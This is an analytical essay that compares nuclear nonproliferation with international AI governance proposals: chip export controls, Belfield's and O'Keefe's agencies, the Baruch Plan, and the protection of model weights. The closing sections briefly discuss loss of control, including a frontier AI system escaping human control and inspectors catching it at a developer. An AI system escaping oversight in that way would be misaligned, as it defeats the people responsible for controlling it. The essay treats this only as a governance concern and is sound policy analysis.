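Belfield proposes that each government first regulate frontier training at home. Developers would give notice of a planned frontier run, later submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually need approval. A company that refused could not accumulate the chips for such a run. An International AI Agency would then harmonise the national rules, monitor compliance and help other countries benefit from the technology, much as the IAEA both promotes and inspects nuclear energy.

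Belfield's equivalent of the NPT is a Secure Chips Agreement. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. They could begin with a register based on reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Random audits and chips that can confirm their location would follow. Belfield expects the threat of being cut off to be effective because chips become outdated within a few years, so nobody can stockpile enough to stay at the frontier.

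*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its title from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech proposing what became the IAEA. It proposes that member states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and together deny chips and large-scale cloud computing to non-members that might undercut them. The shared benefits could include cash, computing capacity or cheap access to models. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme would let a state take shared chips and model weights and then leave. The obvious nuclear example is India, which used a Canadian-supplied reactor for its 1974 nuclear test.

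| Proposal | Duties of existing holders | Duties of aspirants | Main means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Regulate frontier training, accept monitoring, register chips | Meet the same standards before importing many advanced chips | Refusal of new chips |
| O'Keefe | Regulate frontier AI, pay most of the cost of sharing benefits | Join and meet the same standards | Expulsion, loss of chips and cloud access |
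| Hendrycks and colleagues, on terrorists and pariah states | Track chips, protect weights, build in safeguards | Go without advanced chips and dangerous models | Export licences, inspections, controls built into chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Stop training above a compute ceiling | Observe the same ceiling | Chip licensing, built-in limits, seizures and fines |

On paper, Belfield's and O'Keefe's proposals both correct the NPT's main omission, since members would have to regulate their own frontier developers. The penalty, losing access to new chips, would still fall unevenly. It is a serious threat to the United Arab Emirates but a much weaker one to the United States, which is home to Nvidia and directs most of the existing export controls. Taiwan and the Netherlands, which makes essential chip-making machines, could in principle cut off American companies that broke the rules, but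 both depend on American military protection.

O'Keefe acknowledges part of this problem. He thinks his plan would work best if private companies did most frontier development and governments regulated them in good faith. A government that built its own frontier system, or wanted a favoured company to win, would be much harder to hold to the agreement. The IAEA has a similar weakness. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, it works by consent and cannot enforce anything alone.

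### Whether denial would work

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Lauren Kahn, a policy researcher, reject the nuclear model in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They contend that AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers have moved advanced chips into China, and better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Chips also aren't radioactive, so radiation detectors at ports can't find them.

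Smuggled chips do less damage per shipment than smuggled uranium, however. A shipment of 25 kg of highly enriched uranium is roughly enough for a bomb, whereas a cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Chip controls can therefore tolerate far more leakage than uranium controls, as long as the aim is to prevent very large training runs. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also criticizes the analogy but accepts that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs.

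An inspector also learns less from counting chips than from weighing uranium. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 has much the same weapons potential in any country and any decade, while the model that 10^26 operations can produce gets better every year. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a related objection to an "IAEA for AI", arguing that AI capabilities have no equivalent of the nuclear material that inspectors account for. Without one, a new agency might copy the IAEA as an institution but lack the knowledge its inspections depend on.

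The second step, that few actors control the input, is true for now. Horowitz and Kahn call the nuclear regime an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others can't get elsewhere. They expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually, because export controls give them a strong reason to develop substitutes. Belfield thinks this concentration will last, because it took decades and trillions of dollars to build. Either could be right about the most advanced chips, but Chinese chips already dominate their home market.

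Denying states advanced chips has the least support as a way to prevent the worst outcomes. According to Horowitz and Kahn, even one old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. A state that can't buy the best chips ends up with worse models rather than none. It also loses much more than a state that gives up uranium enrichment. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and a country can import reactor fuel, but advanced chips have uses in almost every industry. A state that wants advanced AI will therefore want far more in return for accepting the restriction.

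### Weights, civilian uses and companies

The nuclear analogy is weakest after a model has been trained. Knowing how a nuclear weapon works has often not been enough to build one, because a state also needs the material and considerable practical skill. Sastry and colleagues find no nuclear parallel to the publication of model weights, which lets someone with moderate expertise use a model without paying to train it. Anyone who already has the weights can therefore undo years of chip controls by publishing them, and the NPT offers little guidance on preventing this.

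Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a fairly clear boundary between civilian and military use. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States has civilian agreements on roughly these terms with nearly 50 countries. An AI model that helps chemists discover a medicine, by contrast, may also help someone make a nerve agent. Röhrlich's history qualifies the claim about nuclear technology, since governments had to negotiate the boundary and still quarrel about it. But they could argue over physical quantities, such as the 60 percent to which Iran had enriched its uranium, whereas negotiators on AI would have to start with test results, whose meaning is often disputed.

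Private companies build most AI systems, while governments dominated early nuclear work. Klyman and Piliero report that firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two. They count this as an obstacle, and it does make the spread of AI harder to stop, but it should also make those who already have the technology easier to supervise. A government can fine OpenAI or send inspectors into its offices, which no foreign authority could do to an American weapons laboratory. Klyman and Piliero suggest following the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do.

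### Bombs that need less uranium every year

The amount of uranium needed to make a nuclear warhead has stayed roughly the same for decades. Toner imagines a world in which the amount needed for a small weapon keeps falling, along with the required level of enrichment. At first, the authorities only have to watch large stocks and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

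A rough calculation shows how soon this could happen. Soil contains about three grams of uranium per tonne, of which 0.7 percent is uranium-235. The top metre of a plot of 1,000 square metres weighs about 1,500 tonnes, so it holds

1,500 × 3 × 0.007 ≈ 32 grams of uranium-235.

That is about an 800th of the 25 kg the IAEA uses as its measure. If the amount needed for a bomb fell threefold a year, the slowest of the rates estimated for AI training, the plot would contain enough after about six years. At tenfold a year, it would take three. This calculation ignores the work of extracting the uranium, but using a downloaded model requires no comparable work.

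The thought experiment is a strong argument against trying to keep a fixed capability indefinitely from those who seek it. Early restrictions can still be useful, because a few years of monitoring only enrichment plants would give everyone else time to build shelters and detectors.

If bombs came to need less uranium, the states with tonnes of enriched uranium would still be few and easy to identify, and each stockpile could make more bombs. Monitoring gardens would become hopeless long before monitoring those stockpiles did. Frontier AI developers also keep building new systems, so authorities would have to watch them for dangerous capabilities that smaller actors could not yet produce. Toner explicitly excludes frontier targets and the risk of AI takeover from her argument. She doubts that controls built into chips would stop terrorists, but thinks they might help verify an agreement between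 the United States and China.

### The Baruch Plan

The oldest warning about unequal arrangements comes from 1946, when the United States was the only nuclear-armed state. An American government study, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, proposed an international authority that would control uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, made it harsher by calling for swift punishment of violators that no country could veto.

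The United States offered to give up its bombs, but only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted disarmament first. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes how the negotiations lasted until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The UN commission that had discussed the Baruch Plan closed in 1952, and the IAEA, founded in 1957, had much weaker powers than the plan proposed.

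Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's survival, but that, judging from this period, the support may be "tenuous and cynical". Other scholars attribute the Soviet rejection to the terms, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. This explanation is plausible, but one case isn't enough to confirm it. The Soviet Union already had a bomb project and might have rejected a more generous offer too.

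The clearer lesson is that a state close to acquiring a technology has little reason to accept a permanent disadvantage. China is in roughly that position with AI, since its best open-weight models are only months behind the American frontier. Belfield expects his proposed agency to begin with American allies and without China. That would make it easier to negotiate but leave out the state most able to defect. A state with no chip industry might resent the arrangement just as much but join because it has no alternative.

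Belfield concedes that critics could accuse his agreement of creating the same "unfair divide" as the NPT. He answers that existing American controls already shut some countries out, while his agreement would set out what they must do to be admitted. That is a real improvement if admission depends on how well a state regulates AI, but it would be worth little if members changed the standard whenever a rival came close to meeting it.

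### Holders outside inspection

The NPT requires no inspections in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) says that nuclear-armed states and states with a Security Council veto can protect themselves and their allies from sanctions. It recommends that AI rules prevent powerful actors from doing the same.

For nuclear weapons, the exemption is unfair but compatible with the treaty's main purpose, which is to prevent new arsenals. Accidents aside, an existing warhead in storage does little harm until somebody decides to use it. An AI system can cause damage while its developer is still training or testing it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. If an AI agency inspected only countries without frontier developers, it would never visit any of the five American companies that use the most computing power, and its inspectors would be working where loss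 of control is currently least likely to begin.

Governments have used other arrangements for dangerous technologies. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes no exception for states that already had chemical weapons, so the United States and Russia had to declare their stocks and destroy them under inspection. *Cold War to Code War*, published by the campaign group ControlAI, cites the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which the two superpowers limited some of their nuclear weapons and prepared the way for later reductions while remaining bitter rivals.

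Belfield describes how the first of these agreements worked without on-site inspectors, whom the Soviet Union opposed. Each side used satellites, seismographs and spies instead. Large data centres are also visible from space, but a photograph can't show which model is inside or how it behaves. Verifying an agreement about loss of control would therefore require more access than verifying one about the number of missiles.

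### Inequality written into law

The NPT's cut-off date and its indefinite extension together turned a temporary lead into a permanent legal status. A list of favoured countries has the same effect, but a compute threshold doesn't, because it applies the same rule to any company that trains a large enough model.

The closest AI has come to such a list is the American AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three groups and set caps for the middle one. It was due to take effect in mid-May, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), but the government abandoned it before companies had to comply. Unequal treatment in AI has therefore been more unstable than permanent so far. That may not reassure countries in the middle group, since rules dropped within four months could return as quickly.

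According to Röhrlich, Eisenhower wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but also to make nuclear technology respectable and shape the new world order. O'Keefe has a similar ambition and openly presents his plan as a way for the United States and its democratic allies to lead. A proposal that serves its sponsor's interests can still make everyone safer, but an aspirant would reasonably want the sponsor's privileges to lapse on a fixed date unless the members renewed them. The NPT had an expiry date until its members made the treaty permanent, though they still review it about every five years.

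### How researchers use the comparison

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that try to draw lessons for AI from nuclear history in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). She sorted them into studies of the first years of nuclear technology, of strategy between rival powers, of international institutions, and of domestic safety regulation.

Few of these researchers want to copy a nuclear institution. Hatz finds that they mostly use the comparison to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn what is likely to fail, and to make it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. The comparison can serve these purposes even where the technologies differ, and sometimes the differences are instructive. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't support the four-step argument, which requires the technologies to be alike in the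 respects that make denial work.

Her sample also can't show whether most experts find the comparison helpful. She included only works that engage closely with the nuclear domain and draw recommendations from it, so researchers who think the comparison is a mistake are probably underrepresented.

The research on domestic safety has little to do with nonproliferation, but it may matter most for those who already have a dangerous technology. Nuclear power station operators face strict rules because they have such a technology. Before running a reactor, they must show the regulator that the risks are acceptably low. Some of the works in the review recommend the same principle for AI, called "affirmative safety", along with incident reports and compulsory insurance. This is harder to show for AI, because engineers can calculate many of the ways a reactor might fail, and nobody can yet do this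 for a frontier model.

### What transfers to misuse and to loss of control

For deliberate misuse, it makes sense to focus on aspirants, as nuclear nonproliferation does, because the danger comes from people who want a capability and can't yet get it. The most transferable practice is probably that of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members ask who a buyer is and what the goods are for. This practice suits DNA suppliers better than chip suppliers, because a would-be attacker needs the DNA however good the models become but can soon manage with very few chips. Model weights also deserve protection like that of nuclear material while only a few companies have them, but this protection no longer helps once the weights are published.

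Unlike the NPT, restrictions on misuse should therefore have an expected end. They can delay a capability for months or perhaps years, and governments can use that time to build defences. A treaty to keep the capability from aspirants permanently would require the kind of searches in Toner's thought experiment.

To prevent loss of control, AI governance should track large facilities, as the nuclear model does, but should not exempt those who already own them. The hazard comes from building and running the most capable systems, whatever their owner intends. Only a few companies can do this at any one time because the largest training runs keep getting bigger, so authorities wouldn't have to search more places each year. Reactor safety law and arms control between rivals are better precedents than the NPT because both restrain actors that already have the technology.

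The two answers differ because cheaper methods affect misuse and loss of control differently. They increase the number of people who could misuse a given capability, but the newest systems, whose behaviour nobody yet understands, still appear first at a handful of developers. This would change if some fixed degree of autonomy proved enough for a system to escape human control. The first such system would probably appear at one of those developers, where inspectors might catch it. Later, smaller actors could build their own, and inspecting a few developers would no longer be enough, just as inspecting a few nuclear sites would not be enough if usable uranium were common in the soil.
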